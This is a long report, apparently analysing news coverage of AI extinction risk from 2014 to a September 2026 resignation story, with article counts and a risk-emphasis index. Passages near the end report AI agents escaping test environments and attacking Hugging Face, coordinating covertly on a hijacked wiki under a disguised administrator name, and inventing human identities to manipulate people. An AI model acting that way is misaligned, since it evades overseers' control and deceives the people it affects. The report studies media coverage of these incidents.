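Careful journalists also associate AI risk with science fiction. An interviewer for the Columbia Journalism Review asked John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, whether AI was a threat worth considering when the Bulletin set its Doomsday Clock, and apologized for having Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, in mind. Mecklin replied soberly that experts disagreed about whether machine superintelligence would ever happen, and the interviewer then asked about his favorite apocalyptic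 movie.

However, Benj Edwards of the technology site Ars Technica told Weiss-Blatt that films help to explain why alarm about AI spreads so easily, because everyone has grown up expecting machines to take over. Both effects are possible, since a familiar plot can make a story easier to sell and harder to believe. Writers also use the same films for opposite purposes. Among five articles that Horváthová read closely, one in the Daily Mail announced that killer robots were no longer a "sci-fi dystopia", while a Guardian opinion piece brought up *Terminator 2* in the course of dismissing talk of human extinction. (Five articles is very few, and Horváthová states openly that she opposes the focus on distant dangers.)

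Film references did not fade as coverage of long-term risk grew, though one would expect them to if science fiction had kept the subject out of the news. In September 2026, when extinction was being widely covered, Ara's *The day that AI became the new villain of the movie* (2026) opened with the standard thriller plot in which a villain shuts down a city's power and hospitals. The association with films may well make coverage worse, but no one has tested whether editors turned stories down because of it.

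### Balance, and the lesson from climate change

A reporter who can't tell which expert is right often quotes one from each side. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, showed how this can mislead readers. They sampled 636 articles on global warming from four leading US newspapers, published between 1988 and 2002, and found 340 that dealt with whether people were contributing to it.

| How the article treated the human contribution | Articles | Percent |
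|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and purely natural ones | 179 | 53 |
| Both views, with more stress on human causes | 120 | 35 |
| Both views, with more stress on the doubts | 21 | 6 |
| Human causes only | 20 | 6 |

Boykoff and Boykoff compared the articles with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the research for governments. The IPCC had found growing agreement that people were affecting the climate. By that standard, the articles that treated both sides most evenly misled readers about how much agreement there was.

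Coverage of climate change had started out closer to the science. In 1988 a NASA scientist testified to Congress, Margaret Thatcher gave a speech on the subject, and a heat wave and drought hit North America. Most articles from that year and the next stressed human causes. Editors got a news peg and an official debate in the same year, so it is impossible to tell from this case which matters more. Coverage then became more evenly divided even as the evidence got stronger. By 1990, a small group of skeptics had become regular sources, and politicians had replaced scientists as the people reporters cited most.

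Boykoff and Boykoff take their explanation from earlier researchers, who called balance "a surrogate for validity checks". The typical reporter has neither the time nor the expertise to check a scientific claim, and so quotes an opponent instead. Boykoff and Boykoff also note that equal time favors familiar ideas, because new ones take longer to explain. This probably matters for AI, because it takes several minutes to explain properly why a trained system might resist correction, but only one sentence to dismiss the idea as science fiction.

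Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) objected to the study because surveys had repeatedly found that Americans accepted the scientific consensus, so it was unclear whom the balanced coverage had misled. It also argued that Boykoff and Boykoff had mishandled the relationship between science and policy, and this objection has merit. They counted articles as biased for giving equal attention to voluntary and mandatory action on emissions, as 78 percent of the relevant articles did. But whether to make people cut emissions is partly a political question, which science alone cannot settle.

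The comparison with AI fails at the most important step, because Boykoff and Boykoff could measure the articles against a consensus, while informed people are divided on long-term risk. The nearest equivalent to the IPCC's reports is the International AI Safety Report. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the safety report's 2026 finding that today's systems aren't capable of making humanity lose control, but the dispute is mostly about later systems. An article that quotes a worried researcher and a skeptical one therefore describes a real disagreement. It can still mislead readers about how many experts hold each view, because two quotations look the same whether experts are split 50–50 or 95–5.

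Expert disagreement also explains shallow coverage better than it explains missing coverage. Newspapers constantly report disputes that their reporters can't settle, such as those about inflation. In the five articles Horváthová read closely, writers tended to quote an influential person on the risk and then change the subject, giving little space to how it might happen. Coverage also depends on which experts a reporter calls. Kate Devlin of King's College London told the Reuters Institute that she talks to the press partly to correct misperceptions about AI. A reporter who mostly called academics like her would probably have heard more reassurance than alarm.

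### The case for giving it little space

Perhaps editors gave long-term risk little attention because it deserved little. The failure of earlier predictions is one reason to think so. In September 2025, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) assessed a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Shariatmadari pointed out that history is full of failed predictions of catastrophe, from Malthus to the Y2K bug, and that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But Shariatmadari added that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. UnHerd (2026) argued that extinction is unlikely because humanity has already survived plagues, ice ages and nuclear bombs. This argument is weaker, because only a species that had survived could make it.

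Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that people who put a percentage on extinction have no basis for the number, and that working in the industry makes someone a less reliable commentator. He gives little weight to a Nobel Prize either, because one laureate forecasts extinction while another forecasts the end of all disease. He also thinks the warnings put the blame in the wrong place. When an OpenAI model got out of a test environment in 2026 and reached the data platform Hugging Face, many reports said that it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell instead blamed poor security at OpenAI, which had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

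The best-known objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms. Nature's editors made it in a June 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They argued that such talk encourages countries to race each other to build an all-powerful machine, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that AI companies warn of dangerous AI so that nobody will notice their data theft and energy use, and she recommended exposing this tactic.

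Unlike Bender, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, leaves open what the executives believe, but she argues that existential risk is a convenient subject for companies that would rather not discuss harms people already know about. She also finds the timing suspicious, because the executives' warnings came just as opposition to data centers and AI in classrooms was growing. Ball thinks many of the people issuing warnings are sincere, but he cites a similar point from the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, that such claims can be a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends them to be.

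The argument that long-term risk distracts attention from societal harms does not fit the available article counts very well. In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, about seven times as many articles covered societal harms as mentioned long-term risk. If every article that mentioned long-term risk had covered societal harms instead, that coverage would have risen by at most 14 percent. However, the sample ends in October 2024, and a prominent warning can take up much of a minister's time without displacing many articles. Experiments on readers, discussed later in this report, test the argument more directly. Karen Hao, who has covered AI for the Wall Street Journal and The Atlantic, told Weiss-Blatt that long-term worries grow out of real short-term ones, which would mean the two compete less for attention.

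Even if the critics are right about the claims, editors may not have weighed them. Some experts had, including the mostly skeptical researchers who met at Asilomar in 2009, and a reporter who relied on them had good reason to give the story little space. But Vicsek and colleagues found only a few articles that called superintelligence unrealistic, and far more that never mentioned it. Ball himself complains that the media are "so ill-equipped to handle such claims". If he is right, decades of neglect are poor evidence that journalists had examined the claims and rejected them.

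### Movements and funders

Weiss-Blatt complains that reporters quote the warnings without explaining where they come from. She traces them to two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism. The rationalists gathered around Yudkowsky's essays and the online forum LessWrong. Effective altruists try to work out where charitable money does the most good, and many concluded that even a small chance of extinction justifies a great deal of spending. Weiss-Blatt names three main funders, the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn and the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. She adds that the Future of Life Institute, which lobbies for strict regulation, received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021.

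She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. The movements' influence is undisputed, since their own members boast about it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies.

Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, makes a similar complaint but reaches a very different conclusion. Émile Torres, a philosopher who belonged to these circles from 2009 to 2019, uses the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres argues that the AI companies and the people warning about AI came out of the same movement, whose ultimate goal is a civilization of digital "posthumans" spread across the universe. Weiss-Blatt regards the fear of extinction as hysteria, whereas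 Torres thinks extinction is the likely outcome even if the companies succeed, because machines that shared this worldview would replace biological people. Torres says only a handful of journalists, such as Kelsey Piper and Ezra Klein, know the background.

Both are right that readers should know who pays for a warning, but the funding can't show whether the argument is sound, and the same is true of companies' warnings. Wiener and Good made versions of the argument decades before either movement existed. Organized money doesn't explain the earlier neglect either. Yudkowsky co-founded his research institute in 2000, and for many years it got very little coverage. The movement's own habits may have contributed. When Chivers was writing a book about rationalists, he found them hard to approach and wary of journalists.

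Philanthropists now pay for some AI reporting as well. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, advertised the Tarbell Fellowship for 2025. The fellowship offered journalists training in AI, a $50,000 stipend and nine months at an outlet such as TIME, the Guardian or Bloomberg. Its backers have included Open Philanthropy, which distributes Moskovitz's money.

Foundations and newsrooms that make such arrangements usually reply that editors keep full control over what they publish. That is a good answer to the charge that donors dictate stories, but a newspaper short of money will still have more reporters on the subjects somebody else is willing to pay for. No study seems to have compared the fellows' articles with those of colleagues who cover AI at the same outlets. By the post's own account, its evidence that AI journalism has an impact is anecdotal.

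### Was the press slow?

Some writers think the press gave the dangers of AI too little attention, even in 2026. *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026), a column in The Spectator, describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a Ukrainian petrol station after an onboard chip, not a human, chose the final target. The news got a few paragraphs in a few places. On the same weekend, by the columnist's "unscientific count", the media ran 156 articles about hosepipe bans. The attack was an immediate harm rather than a long-term risk, but its limited coverage is some evidence against the theory that AI dangers go unreported only because they lack victims and a date.

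Mecklin stated the general principle behind this complaint in 2022, when he said the Bulletin covers "the most important things first" because without attention to existential threats there won't be a civilization left for the other issues. He was talking mainly about nuclear weapons and climate change. An editor who applied the rule to every prediction of extinction would put even implausible ones first, so someone still has to judge how likely each danger is.

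In-depth reporting takes time, and few newsrooms pay for it. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, wrote in 2024 that competition discourages it, because shallow or sensational technology stories cost less and often attract more readers. He thinks the best reporting appears in specialist publications. Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, says that industry sources lead most AI coverage and that reporters often believe them too readily. It also notes some sensational stories about killer robots. Long-term risk and immediate harms may therefore have competed for coverage more with product news than with each other.

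## Which events changed coverage between 2014 and mid-2026

From 2014 on, famous scientists, executives and campaigners gave the press quite a few dated events to report on long-term risk, through open letters, books, interviews and resignations. Some came just before a clear rise in coverage, but others that seemed just as newsworthy made little difference. If a lack of dated events had kept long-term risk out of the news, coverage should have risen after each one.

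### Before and after

Researchers usually study such an event by counting the relevant articles for some weeks before and after it. They also have to check what else happened in those weeks and whether any increase lasted, which is harder than counting.

Couaran, Pathania and Nair (2026), in *Framing Generative AI Governance in Online News*, used this design on 1,116,091 articles that dealt with both generative AI and its governance. The articles were published between November 2022 and June 2026 and came from GDELT, a project that monitors online news worldwide. For each of 11 policy milestones, the researchers compared equal periods before and after. Each period lasted up to 90 days but stopped at the next milestone, so that one event's coverage would not count toward another's. For three milestones this left less than three weeks, and the researchers call those results only indicative.

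In the spring of 2023, this rule would have left very few days to compare. Campaigners published a letter calling for a pause in AI development in late March, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton announced on May 1 that he had left Google, and a one-sentence statement on extinction followed on May 30. The rule would allow 29 days on each side of Hinton's announcement. It would allow only about two weeks on each side of the letter, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 on March 14. A researcher who finds more alarming coverage in April can't easily say whether the letter or GPT-4 caused it.

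An open letter also generates little coverage compared with everything else the press publishes about AI. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) counted 293,729 articles about generative AI in mainstream European online media from January 2022 to July 2025, or about 6,800 a month. A letter that produced 300 extra articles would raise an average month's total by only 4 percent.

Choosing events by their results is another mistake. A researcher who looks for a warning just before each surge in coverage will usually find one, because somebody is nearly always warning about AI. To learn whether warnings cause surges, the researcher must also look at warnings that weren't followed by a surge.

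The standard expectation about how long a surge lasts comes from the economist Anthony Downs, who described an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972, using ecology as his example. At first, few people besides specialists pay attention to a problem. Then the public becomes alarmed and is enthusiastic about solving it, until people realize what real progress would cost. Interest gradually falls to a low level, though Downs thought this was almost always higher than before the cycle began. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who applied the idea to news. A dramatic event prompts a large number of stories, and then journalists move on unless new events hold their attention. Hayes added that journalists find it hard to make a compelling story out of consensus.

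*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) pointed out that Downs relied on his own impressions and measured nothing. It tested his idea on 2,071 changes to the organization of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982. In the five policy areas that allowed the comparison, such as defense and education, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. This supports Downs on government, but the pattern may not hold for news coverage, because agencies are much harder to get rid of than headlines.

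### Hawking, Musk and Bostrom, 2014 and 2015

Most of the first widely covered warnings in this period had news pegs unrelated to any advance in AI. On May 1, 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three colleagues, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, wrote in The Independent that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "potentially our worst mistake in history". Their peg was the release of *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film. Over the following months, Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter, called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and told an audience at MIT that developing it was like "summoning the demon". In December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", in answer to a question about the software he used to speak.

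In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter signed by Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers. It was calm in tone and called for research on keeping AI reliable and beneficial. A second letter that July called for a ban on autonomous weapons, and writers often confuse the two. For example, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), a useful survey of the British press, places the weapons letter at the start of the year.

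On the five-part yardstick, this coverage did best on placement, since national newspapers and the BBC ran the warnings prominently. It did poorly on mechanism, because comparisons to demons and nuclear bombs convey danger without explaining it, and a reader could finish several of these stories without learning why a machine would harm anybody. The range of sources was also odd, since the two most quoted people were a cosmologist and the head of a car company. Nerlich found one dissenter, the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, who told The Guardian that quite stupid programs could do enormous damage at scale, much as Ebola does without any intelligence. The best piece she mentions is Tim Adams's June 2016 interview with Bostrom for The Guardian, which explained the idea of an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's book was two years old by then, so at least one outlet had returned to the subject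 without a new event to prompt it.

Nobody appears to have published monthly counts for these two years, but the available figures suggest that the warnings changed the volume of coverage very little. In June 2023 Nerlich searched the Nexis news database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found about 200 in British newspapers since 2007, or roughly one a month, and more than 2,000 in all English-language news. The number in the larger group began to rise only around 2017. An article in The Conversation describes a count of newspaper stories about the apocalypse in which AI barely appeared through 2015.

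Both searches probably miss some of the coverage, since a short item quoting Hawking on "the end of the human race" might contain neither search term. But if the warnings of 2014 had started a lasting rise, both counts would probably not have stayed so low. The clearer change was in whom reporters quoted. From 2015 Musk's name appeared more often in Nerlich's British articles, alongside those of Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees. These three had become reporters' regular sources, which made the next warning easier to report.

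### Three warnings in ten weeks

In the pause letter of March 2023, researchers and technology leaders asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 1,000 of them signed it, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The letter was front-page news, but many journalists still found long-term risk comical. At a White House briefing on March 30, people in the room laughed when a Fox News correspondent quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

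Hinton was harder to laugh at because he had helped invent the methods behind modern AI and had worked for Google for a decade. He told the New York Times that he had left so he could speak freely about the dangers. His departure gave reporters a specific event to cover and an expert source who had just given up his stake in the product.

The organizers of the May 30 statement made it very easy to report. It says only that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, they kept it to 22 words because the signers don't necessarily agree on what the threat looks like or how to stop it. More than 350 people signed, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The New York Times covered it the same day in Roose (2023), *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders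 Warn*.

The statement didn't explain how AI might cause a disaster, so reporters had to find explanations themselves. According to Nerlich, the BBC listed four possible disasters from the Center for AI Safety, which had released the statement. People might turn AI into weapons, misinformation might destabilize society, a few people might use AI to gain oppressive power, or humanity might become as dependent on machines as the passengers in the film *Wall-E*. Most outlets offered less than this, but the list left out the fear, shared by many of the signers, of a system that escapes its makers' control.

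People who followed the coverage closely disagreed about how much there was. CNN (2023) complained in its media newsletter that news organizations had treated the statement as "just another headline" and that some had no article about it on their home pages. Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote in Freethink that doomsday scenarios flooded the media during the same period. Her evidence includes a June 2023 Time cover that read "The End of Humanity" and an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, only 13 percent of which concerned positive uses of AI.

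Both descriptions may be accurate. CNN compared the coverage with what one would expect if hundreds of experts said that everyone might die, a standard by which almost any amount would be too little, while Weiss-Blatt compared it with coverage of earlier technologies. Neither counted how many stories mentioned extinction, and the coverage looked wrong to each because of their view of the danger.

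### What the counts show for 2023

Couaran and colleagues' data include a monthly index of how strongly the articles emphasized risk and safety. The index has no stated unit, so only its relative changes are informative. It also covers every kind of danger, from faulty chatbots to extinction, and leaves out articles that don't touch on policy. But it is the only series that spans all the later events.

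| Event | Month before | Month of the event | Month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, late March 2023 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Hinton's departure and the extinction statement, May 2023 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| AI Safety Summit in Britain, November 2023 | 1.63 | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| Resignations at OpenAI, May 2024 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
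| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Resignation at Anthropic, February 2026 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.52 |

In the spring of 2023 the index rose slightly and then fell, while Horváthová's count of British articles about AI as a threat to humanity peaked that May. Both results can be right, because Horváthová counted articles about one danger, while the index measures how much the average article on AI policy emphasized danger in general. If the number of articles about extinction doubled while many more appeared about copyright and homework, her count would rise and the index might not. Her sample also covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether the number rose further in the summer.

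*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study, fits this explanation. Coders sorted articles by whether their main argument concerned short-term risk, long-term risk or neither. From January 2023, the number about short-term risk rose sharply and the number about long-term risk rose more modestly, but most articles made no argument about risk. One article in the long-term group accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette.

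Television coverage is harder to assess. The Columbia Journalism Review searched the TV News Archive through GDELT's interface and found nearly daily stories about chatbots from early 2023, with the business channel CNBC covering them much more than the cable news channels did. The counts are for chatbots in general, and no one seems to have searched the transcripts for mentions of extinction month by month.

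The index did rise in October 2023, to four times its September level. The most likely reason is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* says that the summit, and a conversation between Musk and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on its second day, brought long-term risks to the front of the discussion. Coverage could plausibly have risen before the summit, because reporters knew the date in advance and write previews. President Biden also signed an executive order on AI on October 30.

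However, the index may exaggerate the change. Because it relies partly on keywords, even an article about who attended a summit could raise it if the summit had "safety" in its name. The index also counts immediate harms, and it was nearly as high in January 2024, when fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread online.

The summit is nevertheless the best evidence in this period for the theory that the press follows official debate. The index hardly moved after letters and a famous resignation, but it quadrupled just before governments met. One politician's speech was not enough to raise it, however. The index fell slightly in September 2023, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) cites her speech as a sign of the warning's influence.

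Britain also used the summit to launch a permanent AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute's tests gave reporters an independent check on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Peters and Hogwood found a similar pattern in Washington, where activity continued after the excitement had passed because someone was now responsible for the work.

### The decline, and the first resignations

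AI was no longer a novelty by the time the summit's effects wore off. In April 2024, the GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* reported that the company had largely disappeared from television news. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* analyzed 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after ChatGPT's launch. It found that an early wave of coverage driven by novelty gave way to steadier attention, with education, work and governance among the main themes.

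The index fits Downs's cycle fairly well, at least for a while. It averaged 0.37 in the first nine months of 2023 and 0.66 from February to October 2024, so emphasis on risk stayed higher after the peak than before it. In the second half of 2025 the average fell to 0.26, which is above the 0.17 of late 2022 but lower than in the months before the summit. Whether the index supports Downs therefore depends on which earlier period is used as the baseline.

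Some of the decline may have been a change of vocabulary. Weiss-Blatt complains that as the mood shifted from threat to opportunity, people who had warned about extinction learned to talk about national security and "catastrophic dual-use" instead. If so, a keyword search for "existential risk" will find fewer articles even where campaigners are making much the same argument to the same reporters. Human coders who read the articles could identify the argument in its new wording.

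In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling much more capable systems, left within days of each other. Leike wrote publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products". The index fell that month, even though this was a strong story by ordinary news standards, with a famous company, a date, and a witness from the team responsible. It fell again in June, when current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. No study appears to have counted the articles about these departures, so they may have received plenty of coverage that the broader index doesn't register.

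The best reporting that followed came from Kelsey Piper of Vox, who revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their shares if they criticized the company. She had documents, OpenAI had to respond, and Sam Altman apologized. Her work was excellent in its testing and duration, and it probably made later warnings by employees possible. But it dealt with how OpenAI treated its staff, which reporters could check, and could not establish whether Leike's worries about future systems were sound.

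Public curiosity seems to have followed a similar pattern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the May 30 statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported teenager Adam Raine's suicide and his family's lawsuit against OpenAI. These findings support the researchers' own view that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Searches also measure curiosity, not coverage, and someone who has just read a long article about extinction may feel no need to look it up.

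### A scenario, a book and a statement

Three warnings in 2025 contained more explanation than the earlier ones. The first was *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published on April 3. It describes month by month how AI systems might take over the work of improving themselves, and one of its two endings is human extinction. Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI a year earlier because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and his departure had attracted modest attention. The scenario gave reporters specific, dated predictions, and the New York Times covered it the day it came out. Kevin Roose's article explained the argument, expressed doubts about it, and quoted Ali Farhadi of the Allen Institute for AI, who saw no scientific basis for the forecast. The article was far better on mechanism and testing than most coverage of the 22-word statement.

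Trippenbach and colleagues agree that *AI 2027* won media attention but say it was brief. The index shows no increase, falling by half from March to April. It then jumped to 0.87 in June and fell back to 0.26 in July. Anthropic published its blackmail tests of 16 models in June, which may explain the jump, but nobody has checked. Because the index can more than double and then fall sharply without any famous letter or book, it is too unsteady to support much interpretation of small movements around the events in the table.

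*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September, and the index barely moved that month. The book's publication was the news peg, and much of the coverage was in book reviews like Shariatmadari's. A review is one of the few formats in which a newspaper pays someone to follow an argument from beginning to end and say where it fails, so these pieces matter more than their placement suggests.

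In mid-October the Fox News media critic Howard Kurtz said the press was "suddenly freaking out about AI". *Apocalypse Now?* (Kurtz, 2025) described a year of cheerful coverage, in which people were discovering amusing new uses for chatbots, before the mood changed. His main examples were two opinion pieces, one in the New York Times about prompts that could end the world and one in the Washington Post about whether AI would destroy us. He conceded that the first piece included an optimist from Meta, but guessed that readers would remember the scientist in it who couldn't sleep.

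October 2025 had the least emphasis on risk of any month since December 2022, according to the index. Kurtz was reading two elite newspapers, while the index covers thousands of sites in nine languages, so he may have noticed a real change among the columnists who influence other journalists, or just two articles. His claim needs a count, which he could have made quickly.

A week after his column, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton signed it, as did the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, the former Obama adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The Guardian put the royal couple first in its headline. The list of signers was meant to show that concern about superintelligence crossed political lines, and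 it made the statement easier to report. It also let reporters who were short of time write about the signers instead of superintelligence. The index rose only from 0.20 to 0.24 in November.

### Leaving with a warning

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, posted a resignation letter saying that the world was in peril. He named AI as only one of several connected crises and said he wanted to study poetry. The same week, Zoë Hitzig explained in the New York Times that she had left OpenAI because of its advertising plans, a concern about immediate harms. Many outlets combined the two into a single story about alarmed researchers quitting. As in 2024, there seems to be no published count of these articles. The index was flat in February and doubled in March, which is rather late to reflect a post that spread within two days. It fell again in April, when Anthropic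 announced Mythos Preview.

Hinton, Leike and Sharma each left a leading AI company and warned the public about where the technology was going. Only Hinton's departure coincided with a peak in any count of articles about long-term risk, and Altman's appearance before Congress and the statement on extinction came in the same month. So an insider's resignation is not enough by itself to change coverage, even with a quotable warning.

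It is much less clear what made the difference in Hinton's case. He was by far the most famous of the three, he gave a long interview to a major newspaper instead of posting his thoughts online, and he left five months after ChatGPT's release, when editors were eager for stories about AI. Three cases are too few to choose between these explanations, and there may be others. It would help to find a famous researcher who left when AI was getting little coverage, or an unknown one who left when it was getting a lot.

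## The September 2026 extinction warnings: a case study

Jacob Coxon, an unknown 27-year-old British researcher, left an AI company in September 2026, when AI was constantly in the news. He had studied mathematics and had worked on training new models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His warning drew roughly a hundred times as many views as Mrinank Sharma's had in February. Within a week it had reached breakfast television, the evening news and the president.

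### The break-ins that came first

The summer's first big AI danger story was about an immediate harm. In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, an Associated Press report, Huamani (2026) recalls that OpenAI and Anthropic announced such break-outs about a week apart. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring. Their own announcements gave reporters a news peg and raised fears of models "going rogue".

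Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objected that the word "rogue" makes software sound human, which suits headlines but hinders understanding. Moody counted three major incidents by September 9. In the last to come to light, OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks together. From May 26, they made some edits under a name that looked like an administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "e". OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before anyone announced it. In another incident, agents in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute invented human identities and used them to manipulate people.

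Before Coxon resigned, reporters already had incidents with specific dates, real victims and a company that had kept quiet. This made a warning about losing control sound less like fiction, because the press had already reported a small loss of control. It is not evidence that AI will cause human extinction.

### From a thread on X to the evening news

On Tuesday, September 8, Coxon announced in a series of posts on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out.

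The Wall Street Journal had its story ready the same day. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over ‘Out-of-Control’ AI Fears* (Ramkumar, 2026), Coxon said that colleagues used words like "crunchtime" and "endgame", and that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere, but decided that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across many tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

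The most important reply came 83 minutes after Coxon's post about AI killing everyone. It was from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making AI reliably do what people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. By the next morning, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) had covered both men in one story.

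Hubinger and Coxon made slightly different claims, though few of the people who repeated them together seem to have noticed. Coxon's date was the end of the decade, while Hubinger's ran to 2036. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over those ten years, the chance by the end of 2030 would be between 4 and 5 percent. However, Hubinger said "more than" 10 percent, and he may well expect the risk to be uneven.

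Television coverage followed on Wednesday, September 9. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that today's models did not scare him as much as the prospect of using AI to make AI more intelligent. On the BBC's Newsnight the same day, Geoffrey Hinton called 10 percent a reasonable estimate. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

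By Thursday, news outlets were covering the story from several angles. Anthropic defended its record, and *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* (Koopman, 2026), in the London business paper City AM, treated the dispute as trouble for the company's planned share sale. The trade publication The Information called Coxon a "doomsayer" in a headline. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), on the conservative site Townhall, was already suspicious of him. On Friday the French news agency AFP published an explainer, *Doomsday tech* (2026), which recalled the extinction statement of 2023. By Saturday, *America’s great AI freakout has begun* (2026), in Hindustan Times, was describing worry "around the dinner table".

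The networks led with the story the following week. On Monday, September 14, Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's Today with the words "Doomsday warning!" and told viewers that the country's leading AI developers were calling for a slowdown. The next evening, David Muir led ABC's World News Tonight with President Trump's reply. Muir reported that three of the top AI rivals now agreed it was time to slow down, while Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a high-IQ president. *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a Fox News column attacking both broadcasts, quotes them.

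Any political reporter knows how to cover a story like Muir's, in which the president and some large companies disagreed. By then, politicians of both parties were asking for hearings or a pause, according to Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026). In Hallin's terms, extinction had moved from the sphere of deviance to the sphere of legitimate controversy in about a week. Bennett's theory that reporters follow official debate fits the order of events less well. Sanders had called for AI safeguards before, but he joined this story the day after the Journal broke it, and Trump replied even later.

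### How large the storm was, and whether it lasted

The story easily meets two of the tests for a media storm, suddenness and breadth. It also lasted longer than the required week. The public radio program On the Media gave it an episode on September 19, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), and columnists were still arguing about the coverage on September 24.

The size of the rise in coverage is much harder to establish. The only article count comes from a French news digest, Yaktu's *Les géants de l’IA veulent créer leur propre organe de supervision* (2026). On September 16 it summarized plans by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for a joint body to assess the risks of advanced models, similar to FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The digest listed 150 sources from 66 outlets. That is a lot for one part of the story, but without a figure for an ordinary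 week in August, it doesn't show how much coverage rose. The index used earlier for events from 2023 onward stops in June 2026, and nobody seems to have published counts of television segments or online searches for September.

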